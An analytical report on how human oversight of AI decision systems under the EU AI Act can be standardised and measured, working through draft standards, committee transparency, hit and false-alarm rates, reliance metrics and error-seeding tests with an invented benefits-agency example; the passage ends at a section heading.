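Three other documents cover much of the same material. ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, to a 12-week ballot in November 2025. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14 in December 2025. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* came out in May 2026.

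| Document | Written for | Latest known status | Legal effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Mainly providers | Draft; German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Organisations of all types | Still in development, July 2026 | None of its own under the AI Act |
| AESIA's guide | Providers and deployers | Published; open to revision | None |
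| EDPS's checklist | EU institutions | Published | None |

ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance rather than requirements, so no organisation can fail it. The benefits agency could still use it directly, since it covers every type of organisation and the whole life of a system. A provider cannot count on an international standard to satisfy the AI Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard for managing AI, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because its concept of "risk" differs from the Act's.

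AESIA's guide goes through Article 14 item by item, using an insulin pump and a system that grants aid to families as examples. AESIA says the officials who grant the aid should get plain-language information on how accurate the system's predictions have been and how consistently it treats similar families. Against automation bias, it recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test its users' judgement. The guide is advisory, and AESIA plans to update it as the European standards develop.

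The EDPS developed its checklist from its 2025 report, which argues that oversight often fails because of how organisations set it up. The report calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. One of its examples is from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Another example is Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but management set volume targets, and many notices went out without a proper review.

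Several items on the checklist would address failures like these. The job description should state that overseers may override the system. They should be able to halt it without fear of reprisal, and each shift should have a maximum workload. These items cover the ability to oversee. The checklist also includes measures of performance:

- the error detection rate and how often overseers override the system;
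- operators' average reaction time;
- how often operators agree with one another;
- the accuracy and speed of their responses to anomalies that someone has planted on purpose;
- the results of auditing a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10 per cent.

At the benefits agency, a random 10 per cent sample would contain 1,000 claims, and the system would have got about 50 of them wrong. The agency could use the sample to roughly estimate its overseers' hit rate, if the auditors could establish the right answer for each claim.

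The checklist sets no target for any of these measures. An institution could tick the box for having performance indicators even if its overseers caught only one error in five, because the item covers only whether the indicators exist. The EDPS itself describes the checklist as "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". It also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention should not be in use until it is fixed, but gives no figure for "frequent".

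### Who sits on the committee?

The experts on JTC 21 settle the wording of a draft before any country votes on it, and outsiders cannot easily find out who employs them. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not where the expert works. A code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when sharing information that is not in the official minutes.

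In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but that in a survey of JTC 21, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

The survey is weaker evidence than the Commission suggests. Only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC's newsletter says that it cannot fully guarantee they were representative. If a bare majority of the 146 came from outside industry, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 38 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer came from industry, to 63 per cent, if none of them did. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to declare whom they represent.

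Some groups outside industry have a real role. EU law on standards provides for four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, and ETUC, which represents workers, has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since 2023. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the work. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, also takes part, as do the children's rights group 5Rights and the organisation Algorithm Audit.

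Taking part does not give organisations such as ETUC a vote. In slides for an event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC says that voting goes through the national bodies and that it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each country. It can submit a formal opinion, but says this right has "limited teeth". ETUC also says that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. EU grants offset much of the cost, but these grants have to cover every subject on which an organisation follows standards. ETUC receives €366,000 a year on average and ANEC €1.37 million.

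People outside the committee may have to pay to read a draft. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the text on human oversight and at least €74.40 for the ISO/IEC draft. But access varies by country. BSI offers an option to read the human oversight draft and comment online, and Greece's standards body posted the quality management draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), on its website during the enquiry.

### Should such a committee decide questions of rights?

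Corporate Europe Observatory bases its complaint on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group concludes that the drafting of standards should be open too. It wants the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings to be published, and it wants rules on balanced representation like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

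The Commission replies that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so drafts and minutes are not part of the law. It adds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this view, the public has a right to the text only after the enquiry ends, when comments can no longer change that version. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the court has not ruled on the preparatory documents. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter again on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

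The Commission also defends the large role of industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. It says that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude anyone who provides AI systems, depriving JTC 21 of knowledge it needs. The delays support this argument, since the committee is already short of expertise and would struggle with even less.

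These are good reasons to have company engineers on the committee, but not to keep their employers secret. JTC 21 could publish every expert's affiliation without excluding anyone. The Commission's only answer on that point is that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Technical expertise also cannot determine what share of errors overseers may acceptably miss. The Commission's review is unlikely to settle this either, because the Commission checks drafts against the Act, which contains no such figure, and says it has no power over technical content that meets the legal requirements. If JTC 21 left the figure out of the standard, each provider would choose its own, and the public would have even less say.

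## Which results of oversight can be put into numbers?

An agency can measure almost anything its overseers do, but the easiest numbers to collect are the least informative about whether the overseers catch errors.

In the invented benefits case, the system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Suppose two overseers, A and B, each review all 10,000. A corrects 60 per cent of the wrong decisions but also changes 2 per cent of the right ones, which is A's false-alarm rate. B corrects 30 per cent and has a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent. Both hold the same training certificate and spend six minutes on each claim.

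| Measure | What the agency needs | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training record | A certificate | Complete | Complete |
| Review time | Time stamps | 6 minutes a claim | 6 minutes a claim |
| Override rate | The decision log | 4.9% (490 overrides) | 4.9% (492 overrides) |
| Hit rate | Decisions it knows to be wrong | 60% (300 of 500) | 30% (150 of 500) |
| False-alarm rate | Decisions it knows to be right | 2% (190 of 9,500) | 3.6% (342 of 9,500) |
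| Errors left after review | The above, plus the system's real error rate | 390 | 692 |
| Harm prevented | All of the above, plus the harm each error does | Unknown | Unknown |

A leaves the agency with 110 fewer errors than the software would have made alone, and B leaves it with 192 more, although the two look the same in the first three rows.

### Training records and review time

A training record shows that someone attended a course and perhaps passed a test on it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales for AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out that someone may know that AI models invent facts and still fail to catch an invented fact in their own work under time pressure.

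Time stamps are almost as easy to collect, and they can show that a proper review was impossible. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If the agency's rota provides only 500 of the 1,000 hours that its six-minute reviews need, an inspector can tell something is wrong without watching anyone work. The paper also cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after some promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

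An overseer can spend six minutes on a claim without looking at the right things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code without any outward sign of failure. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident, and some spent time on generic checks that produced no evidence of them. Conversely, a person who clicks on nothing for several minutes may be reading carefully.

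It would be worse still to reward speed. Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but leave it out of the score, because a candidate who sends off the AI's output unread will always be the fastest. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that review time is only meaningful alongside the errors that get through. In Lijo's experiment, a reviewer checked drafts that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of drafts, compared with none before. (The reviewer was itself an AI model, so this illustrates the trade-off rather than showing how people behave.)

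A standard could therefore sensibly set a minimum review time, but meeting the minimum would only show that a proper review was possible.

### The override rate

The override rate includes both right and wrong overrides. A's 490 overrides corrected 300 errors and introduced 190 new ones, while B's 492 corrected 150 and introduced 342. If the agency knew only that an overseer had made 490 overrides, the number of errors left could range from 10, if every override was right, to 990, if every one was wrong.

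Extreme override rates are more informative. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This is convincing over 10,000 claims but not over 20, because a system with a 5 per cent error rate would get 20 in a row right about 36 per cent of the time, leaving the operator nothing to correct.

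The agency can learn much more by re-investigating the overrides, which means reopening about 490 files instead of 10,000. It would find that 61 per cent of A's overrides were right but only 30 per cent of B's. Review reduces the number of errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. But this check doesn't count the errors the overseer missed, so someone who made a single override and got it right would score 100 per cent.

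Lawyers may be more interested in whether the person had any influence, which can also be measured. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) measures it as the share of uncertainty about the final decision that remains once we know what the system did. The share is 0 if the system determines the decision entirely and 1 if it makes no difference.

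Suppose that half of the agency system's outputs are grants, and that overrides are equally common in both directions. Based on those outputs alone, A and B both score about 0.28. A perfect overseer, who corrected all 500 errors and changed nothing else, would score 0.29. Someone who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 1. The measure might help to show that decisions were not solely automated, but not that the person improved them. A low score is not necessarily a bad sign either. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) found that a person's share is often low even when the person has major functions to perform.

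### When does review reduce errors?

Hit and false-alarm rates are the first measures in the table that distinguish A from B. The agency also needs the system's error rate to tell whether an overseer does more good than harm.

Call the system's error rate *e*, the overseer's hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of all decisions, the overseer corrects a share *e* × *h* and spoils a share (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review reduces errors if the first is larger:

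*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *f* gives the break-even condition:

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. An overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, because there are 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. A's ratio of 60 / 2, or 30, is high enough, but B's ratio of 30 / 3.6, or about 8, is too low.

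The required ratio rises as the system improves. The table assumes that A and B keep the same hit and false-alarm rates throughout.

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Ratio needed | Errors left by A | Errors left by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 580 | 1,024 |
| 5% | 500 | 19 | 390 | 692 |
| 2% | 200 | 49 | 276 | 493 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 238 | 426 |

Overseer A introduces more errors than A corrects once the system's error rate falls below about 3.2 per cent, even if A still catches the same share of errors and wrongly changes the same share of right decisions. At an error rate of 1 per cent, even an overseer who caught every error would have to wrongly change fewer than one in 99 right decisions to reduce the total number of errors. In practice, A's rates might change, since the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot.

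The calculation so far treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to (1 − *e*) / (*k* × *e*). With *k* = 3 it is about 6, and B passes. At three points of harm for each miss and one for each false alarm, the agency would have 1,500 points without review and 1,392 with B. If false alarms are twice as bad as misses, the required ratio is 38, double the original, and even A fails. So whether B should keep the job depends partly on how bad misses are compared with false alarms, which B's record doesn't measure.

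Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that review is worthwhile only if its cost, divided by the cost of an error, is less than the drop in the error rate. A reduces the error rate from 5 to 3.9 per cent, a drop of 1.1 points, so reviewing a claim must cost less than 1.1 per cent of what an error costs. A spends 1,000 hours removing 110 errors, or about nine hours for each. Whether that is good value depends on how serious the errors are.

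### Telling errors apart and deciding to act

A low hit rate can mean that an overseer is bad at recognising errors, or that the overseer recognises them but wants more evidence before overriding. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer and colleagues propose separating the two with signal detection theory, the source of the terms "hit" and "false alarm". They call the first quantity sensitivity and the second response bias. Psychologists write sensitivity as *d'* and usually measure response bias by the criterion, *c*:

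*d'* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate to a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, higher rates give positive scores, and lower rates give negative ones.

| | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
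| Overseer A | 0.25 | −2.05 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Overseer B | −0.52 | −1.80 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

A *d'* of zero means that the overseer cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones at all. A positive *c* means that the overseer leans towards leaving decisions alone. Both overseers lean this way, B slightly more, but the main difference is that B is much worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones, and instructing B to intervene more often would not fix that.

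The distinction matters when setting a threshold. If the agency required a hit rate of 80 per cent, A could reach it by overriding on weaker evidence, without getting better at recognising errors. A's false-alarm rate would then rise to about 7 per cent, and about 780 errors would go out, compared with 500 without any review.

An overseer can look excellent by its hit rate, the share of errors it catches, while rejecting most of the correct recommendations it reviews. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test of five AI models as overseers of another AI's recommendations. Together the models caught at least 99 per cent of the planted errors. But as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them, one model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct ones to rejecting 96 per cent.

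Each overseer also has a best criterion, which in Peh and colleagues' formula depends on the odds that a decision is right and on the stakes of each kind of mistake. With 19 right decisions to every wrong one and equal stakes, A should override only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to turn up when a decision is wrong as when it is right. A currently overrides on evidence that is only about eight times as likely. With the stricter criterion, A would catch 45 per cent of errors instead of 60, but would overturn fewer right decisions, and the total number of errors left would fall from 390 to about 346. A requirement to maximise the hit rate would lead A to override on weaker evidence and leave more errors overall.

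These calculations assume that the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two bell curves of equal width, and *d'* is the distance between their centres. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes this as the basic form of the model. If the curves differ in width, *d'* will change when an overseer merely becomes more cautious, so it no longer cleanly separates caution from the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. The formulas also fail at rates of 0 or 100 per cent, where z is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to the number of hits and one to the total number of errors, so someone who caught 10 errors out of 10 gets a hit rate of 10.5 / 11, or about 95 per cent.

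*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that people's judgments can differ in ways that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of words contained a theme, either alone or with one of several kinds of AI help. Neither overall accuracy nor *d'* differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation from the AI had a lower criterion, meaning that they required less evidence before saying the theme was there. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those working alone. The experiment measured the criterion for spotting a theme, not for overriding the AI, so it doesn't show that recommendations make overseers quicker to override.

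### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have developed a separate set of measures. They call reliance appropriate if a person follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found no agreed method for measuring appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments it reviewed.

Two of the simplest measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often the person's final answer matches the system's, and the switch fraction, which is how often the person gives up a different first answer to match it. Neither takes account of who was right. Newer studies use two measures that do, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

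- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the system was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the system's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the system was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 claims alone, then sees the system's answers and may switch. At first, the caseworker is wrong on 100 claims and the system on 50, including 10 that both get wrong. They disagree on the 130 claims that only one of them gets wrong. The system is right on 90 of these, and the caseworker switches on 72, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 80 per cent. The caseworker is right on the other 40 and keeps the original answer on 20, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 50 per cent. After the switches, 48 claims are wrong.

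A second caseworker starts with the same answers but switches on 52 of the 90 claims and all of the 40. Both caseworkers have switched on 92 of 130 claims, so their switch fractions are identical, but the second ends up with wrong answers on 88 claims. The switch fraction therefore has the same weakness as the override rate.

RAIR and RSR leave out the 10 claims on which the caseworker and the system made the same mistake. These may be the worst errors for a claimant, because nothing alerts anyone to them. An older approach counts them as over-reliance. That is also questionable, since the caseworker would have made the same mistake without the system.

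Both measures also require the person to decide before seeing the system's decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments worked this way, but overseers like A and B normally see it first. The agency would have to change the job so that they decide first, at least for a sample of claims, and would then be measuring a somewhat different job. It can't use a questionnaire about trust instead, because people may trust a system that usually agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

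### Noticing an error and acting on it

To correct an error, an overseer has to notice it and then act on it. A's 60 per cent hit rate could mean that A noticed 60 per cent of the errors and corrected them all, or that A noticed 75 per cent and corrected 80 per cent of those. In the first case, A might need better training or more information. In the second, the agency should find out why A left known errors uncorrected, since a manager may have discouraged overrides, as happened in some Polish job centres.

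Gaube and colleagues list different preconditions for noticing a problem and for intervening. To notice a problem, overseers need the right information and must pick out the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a workable intervention. An agency could measure the two steps separately by letting overseers record a doubt about a decision without having to override it. The share of wrong decisions that overseers doubt would show how much they notice, and the share of those doubted wrong decisions that they then correct would show how often they act.

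Detecting an error and correcting it can fail independently, even when software does the detecting. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the main US food aid programme. It assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect and that staff correct 80 per cent of those, so 64 per cent of detectable errors are flagged and corrected. When ordinary reviews supplement the AI, failed corrections are a more serious weakness than missed errors, because an ordinary review may still catch an error the AI doesn't flag, whereas nobody looks again at a flagged case after a failed correction.

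People can also override individual errors without noticing that the whole system has deteriorated. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in stages from 90 per cent to zero. The participants overrode some of its wrong answers, but afterwards only six mentioned that it had become less reliable. Even when asked directly, only 18 said that the system had changed. A hit rate for individual decisions wouldn't have shown that most participants missed the decline, which matters if overseers are also supposed to report a faulty system.

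### Errors left, compared with what?

The number of errors left after review is the measure closest to what claimants experience, but a standard needs a comparison to turn that number into a pass or a fail. The standard could require the person and the system together to make fewer errors than the system alone, the person alone, or the better of the two.

Suppose the agency's caseworkers would make 800 errors if they decided the 10,000 claims without the system. A leaves 390 errors and passes all three tests. B leaves 692, which is better than the caseworkers alone but worse than the system alone, so B fails the first and third tests. An overseer who approved everything unread would leave 500 errors and also pass the second test, but only because the system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers.

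The comparison with the system alone has the opposite weakness, because an overseer can pass it easily when the system is bad. If the system alone made 1,500 errors, an overseer who reduced them to 1,000 would pass, even though claimants would be better off if the agency switched the system off and left the decisions to its caseworkers, who would make 800 errors.

In the heart-sound experiment, the result depended on the comparison. At first, participants using the AI were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the AI alone. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done before seeing its answers. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that oversight needs clearly defined success criteria, and offer these two comparisons as alternatives.

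The comparison with the system alone best fits a law such as the AI Act, under which oversight is meant to reduce the risks of a system in use. The comparison with the person alone is more useful for deciding whether to use the system at all. Requiring people working with the system to beat the better of the two covers both questions but is much harder to satisfy. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Research cited by Peh and colleagues suggests that people working with AI often fall short of synergy, although on average they do better than people working alone.

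Whichever comparison a standard uses, the agency has to count the errors it missed as well as those it caught. If A's workload doubled at the same hit rate, corrected errors would rise from 300 to 600 and missed errors from 200 to 400. Only the increase in corrected errors would appear in the agency's records, where it might look like better oversight.

A better system may not reduce the errors left, either. In a mathematical model by Lijo, a worker balances the time spent checking against the time a missed error would take to deal with later. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, the best policy leaves errors in about 0.85 per cent of cases, or 85 in 10,000. This figure is the same whether the system gets 500 or 1,000 of those cases wrong, because the worker checks less carefully when errors are rarer. Fewer errors get through only when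 the system's own error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, at which point checking is no longer worth the time and the worker stops. The model leaves out false alarms, so it couldn't describe B, but it suggests that a standard-setter shouldn't automatically blame overseers when a software upgrade fails to reduce the final error rate.

### Harm prevented

Harm is the hardest result to count, because the agency needs to know which errors its overseers correct, which they introduce, and how much harm each one does. Suppose the 300 errors A corrects are all overpayments and the 190 A introduces are all wrongful refusals. The agency ends up with 110 fewer errors, but 190 more people go without money they are entitled to. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an overpayment (300 / 190), A's work does more harm than good, even though it passes the break-even test and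 all three comparisons.

The agency could at least report hit and false-alarm rates separately for grants and refusals, which would show this pattern without requiring the agency to decide how harmful each kind of error is. It would need more files with known answers, and it would still treat every wrongful refusal as equally harmful.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists several roles for a human in the loop besides improving accuracy, including giving reasons for decisions, treating people with dignity and being accountable for the outcome. The agency could count how many of its refusal letters give reasons, but it couldn't judge from a low error rate whether claimants had received a fair hearing.

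## How can overseers be tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

To calculate an overseer's hit rate, the agency needs decisions it knows to be wrong. It can plant them among real claims, have someone decide a sample again without seeing the original decisions, wait to see how claims turn out, or run a trial before the system goes live. Because errors are rare, even a large test may contain too few of them to measure an overseer's hit rate.

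### How many errors does a test need?

The precision of a hit rate depends on the number of errors in the test, not the number of claims. For a margin of *m* either way at 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *n* is the number of errors, *p* is the expected hit rate, and 1.96 is the value on a standard bell curve that corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. Overseer A's hit rate is about 60 per cent. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the agency needs 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 errors. A would have to review about 1,840 claims to encounter that many errors if 5 per cent of outputs were wrong, and about 9,200 if 1 per cent were wrong.

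A pass mark needs a different calculation. Suppose a standard requires a miss rate below 5 per cent. An overseer who misses exactly 5 per cent of errors has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, chance of catching 60 in a row. So if an overseer catches about 60 errors without a miss, the agency can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the overseer meets the standard. Lijo gives the general rule for audits of AI drafts. After *k* clean audits, one can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

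| What the agency wants to show | Errors needed | Claims to review if 5% are wrong | Claims to review if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate near 60%, to within 10 points | 92 | 1,840 | 9,200 |
| Hit rate near 60%, to within 5 points | 369 | 7,380 | 36,900 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses in the test | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with one miss in the test | 93 | 1,860 | 9,300 |

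A test that allows no misses will often fail good overseers. Someone who misses only 2 per cent of errors would fail it about 70 per cent of the time. Allowing one miss in 93 errors reduces that to about 56 per cent.

The numbers apply to one overseer, or to a team that the agency scores as a unit. A team's hit rate of 60 per cent might mean that half its members catch 90 per cent of errors and the other half catch 30 per cent. Scoring ten people separately to within 10 percentage points would take about 920 errors.

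### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that the agency deliberately places among real outputs. Since the agency made the error, it knows the right answer and doesn't have to investigate thousands of claims to find 92 mistakes.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, did this in the breast-screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part. They had to invent names, birth dates and record numbers, attach suitable medical histories, and keep the results out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test. None reported recognising a test case.

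The benefits agency would need similar care. Each seeded claim needs a fictitious claimant with a believable work history, and the software must stop the letter from being sent. If preparing each file took an hour (an invented figure), 92 seeds would take 92 hours. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only where this does not harm the operators' performance or the people whose cases they handle.

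Seeding measures the hit rate well because the overseers are doing their ordinary work and the right answer is certain. Unless the agency also plants correct decisions, as Evans and colleagues did, it measures false alarms poorly, and an overseer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

However, seeding also makes errors more common in the work. If A reviewed 1,000 claims with 50 natural errors and the agency added 92 seeds, the share of wrong outputs would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. Evans and colleagues added their cases so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent of the workload, but each radiologist then saw only about eight test cases, too few to score anyone individually. The researchers also could not control which radiologist read which case, so they treated the whole practice as one observer.

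### Blind second review

A second reviewer decides a random sample of claims again from the files, without seeing what the system or the overseer decided. The EDPS wants samples to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. A 10 per cent sample would contain about 50 errors, so the agency's estimate of A's hit rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. At six minutes a claim, the review would take 100 hours, and longer if the reviewers had to check facts with employers or banks.

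This method uses the system's real errors, so it is a good way to learn which kinds overseers miss. But it depends heavily on the accuracy of the second reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time, on right and wrong outputs alike. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would mark about 95 as wrong, but half of those would be right. A would have changed only about 29 of the 95, so A's hit rate would appear to be 31 per cent instead of 60. The agency could correct most of this distortion by fully investigating the 95 marked outputs and discarding those that turned out to be right.

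If the reviewer and the overseer make the same mistakes, for instance because both use the same outdated rule, the hit rate will look too high. Agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that both are right, because even very different readers can miss the same things. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists read mammograms that an AI system had already read. They missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed.

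### Later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, as when a claimant wins an appeal or a fraud inquiry finds hidden income. Matching these outcomes to old decisions is inexpensive because the agency already keeps most of the records, and it can reveal facts that were missing from the file. But it is slow, and the agency may have changed its software or staff by the time the results arrive.

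The greater difficulty is that outcomes often exist only for people who were approved. Suppose an employer's system rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, an overseer reinstates 20, and the employer hires those 20 along with the 100 the system chose. The employer can later judge whether the 20 reversals were right. It will never see how the other 880 would have done the job, so it can't count the good candidates the overseer missed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. It also affects bail decisions, since a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial.

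The employer could hire a few rejected applicants at random to see how they perform, but that would be expensive. It could instead assign applications to overseers at random, so that each receives a similar mix, and compare the results. If a lenient overseer approves 30 per cent and a strict one 20 per cent, the performance of the lenient overseer's extra hires gives some idea of how the applicants the strict one turned away would have performed. The comparison gives no information about applicants whom both would reject. The benefits agency is better placed, because it can reopen a refusal and check whether the claimant met the conditions at the time.

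Hindsight can also distort the result. When radiologists re-examine old mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer, estimates of how many cancers the original reader missed range from 10 to 35 per cent, according to Evans and colleagues. The estimate depends partly on whether the radiologists know about the diagnosis. An agency that re-examines an old approval after discovering fraud should therefore not tell the reviewer about the fraud.

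### Trials before deployment

Before launch, the agency can give its overseers a prepared set of claims and score their decisions. Langer and colleagues describe studies of this kind, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A trial can reveal weak oversight before it harms anyone. The agency can also make fair comparisons, for instance by randomly assigning overseers to two versions of the screen. If overseers also decided some claims without the system, as the EDPS recommends doing periodically, the agency could compare how well they decide with and without it.

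If half the outputs were wrong, a test with 92 errors would need 184 claims and take each overseer about 18 hours. If only 1 per cent were wrong, it would take 920 hours, or about half a working year. Trials therefore tend to make errors far more common than they are at work.

Langer and colleagues add that such studies need people trained in experimental methods, and that the results may not transfer to another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat a trial. A software update can change which errors the system makes, and a new overseer will not have taken part in the earlier trial.

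### People miss more when errors are rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people looked for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. Their miss rate also rose, from 10 per cent when targets were common to 31 per cent when targets appeared in 2 per cent of pictures.

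Fleck and Mitroff let another group press a key to take back their previous answer, and this group missed only 10 per cent of the rare targets. They concluded that people had often noticed the target but answered "no" too quickly. They doubted that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, would be affected by this problem.

The mammogram study suggests that it does. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers during normal work. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, but they would have expected radiologists to try harder with apparently real patients, which should have made the clinic results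 better.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports similar effects in specialists reading cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. It attributes much of the effect to people using a stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets are rare, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. It suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

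A kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The agency's overseers might similarly catch most errors involving undeclared income but miss most of those involving an unusual residency rule.

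All these experiments used images. Checking a benefit claim is slower and involves more reasoning, so the effect could be smaller or larger there. Either way, a standard that accepts hit rates from trials should require the agency to report how common errors were in those trials.

### How seeding changes what it measures

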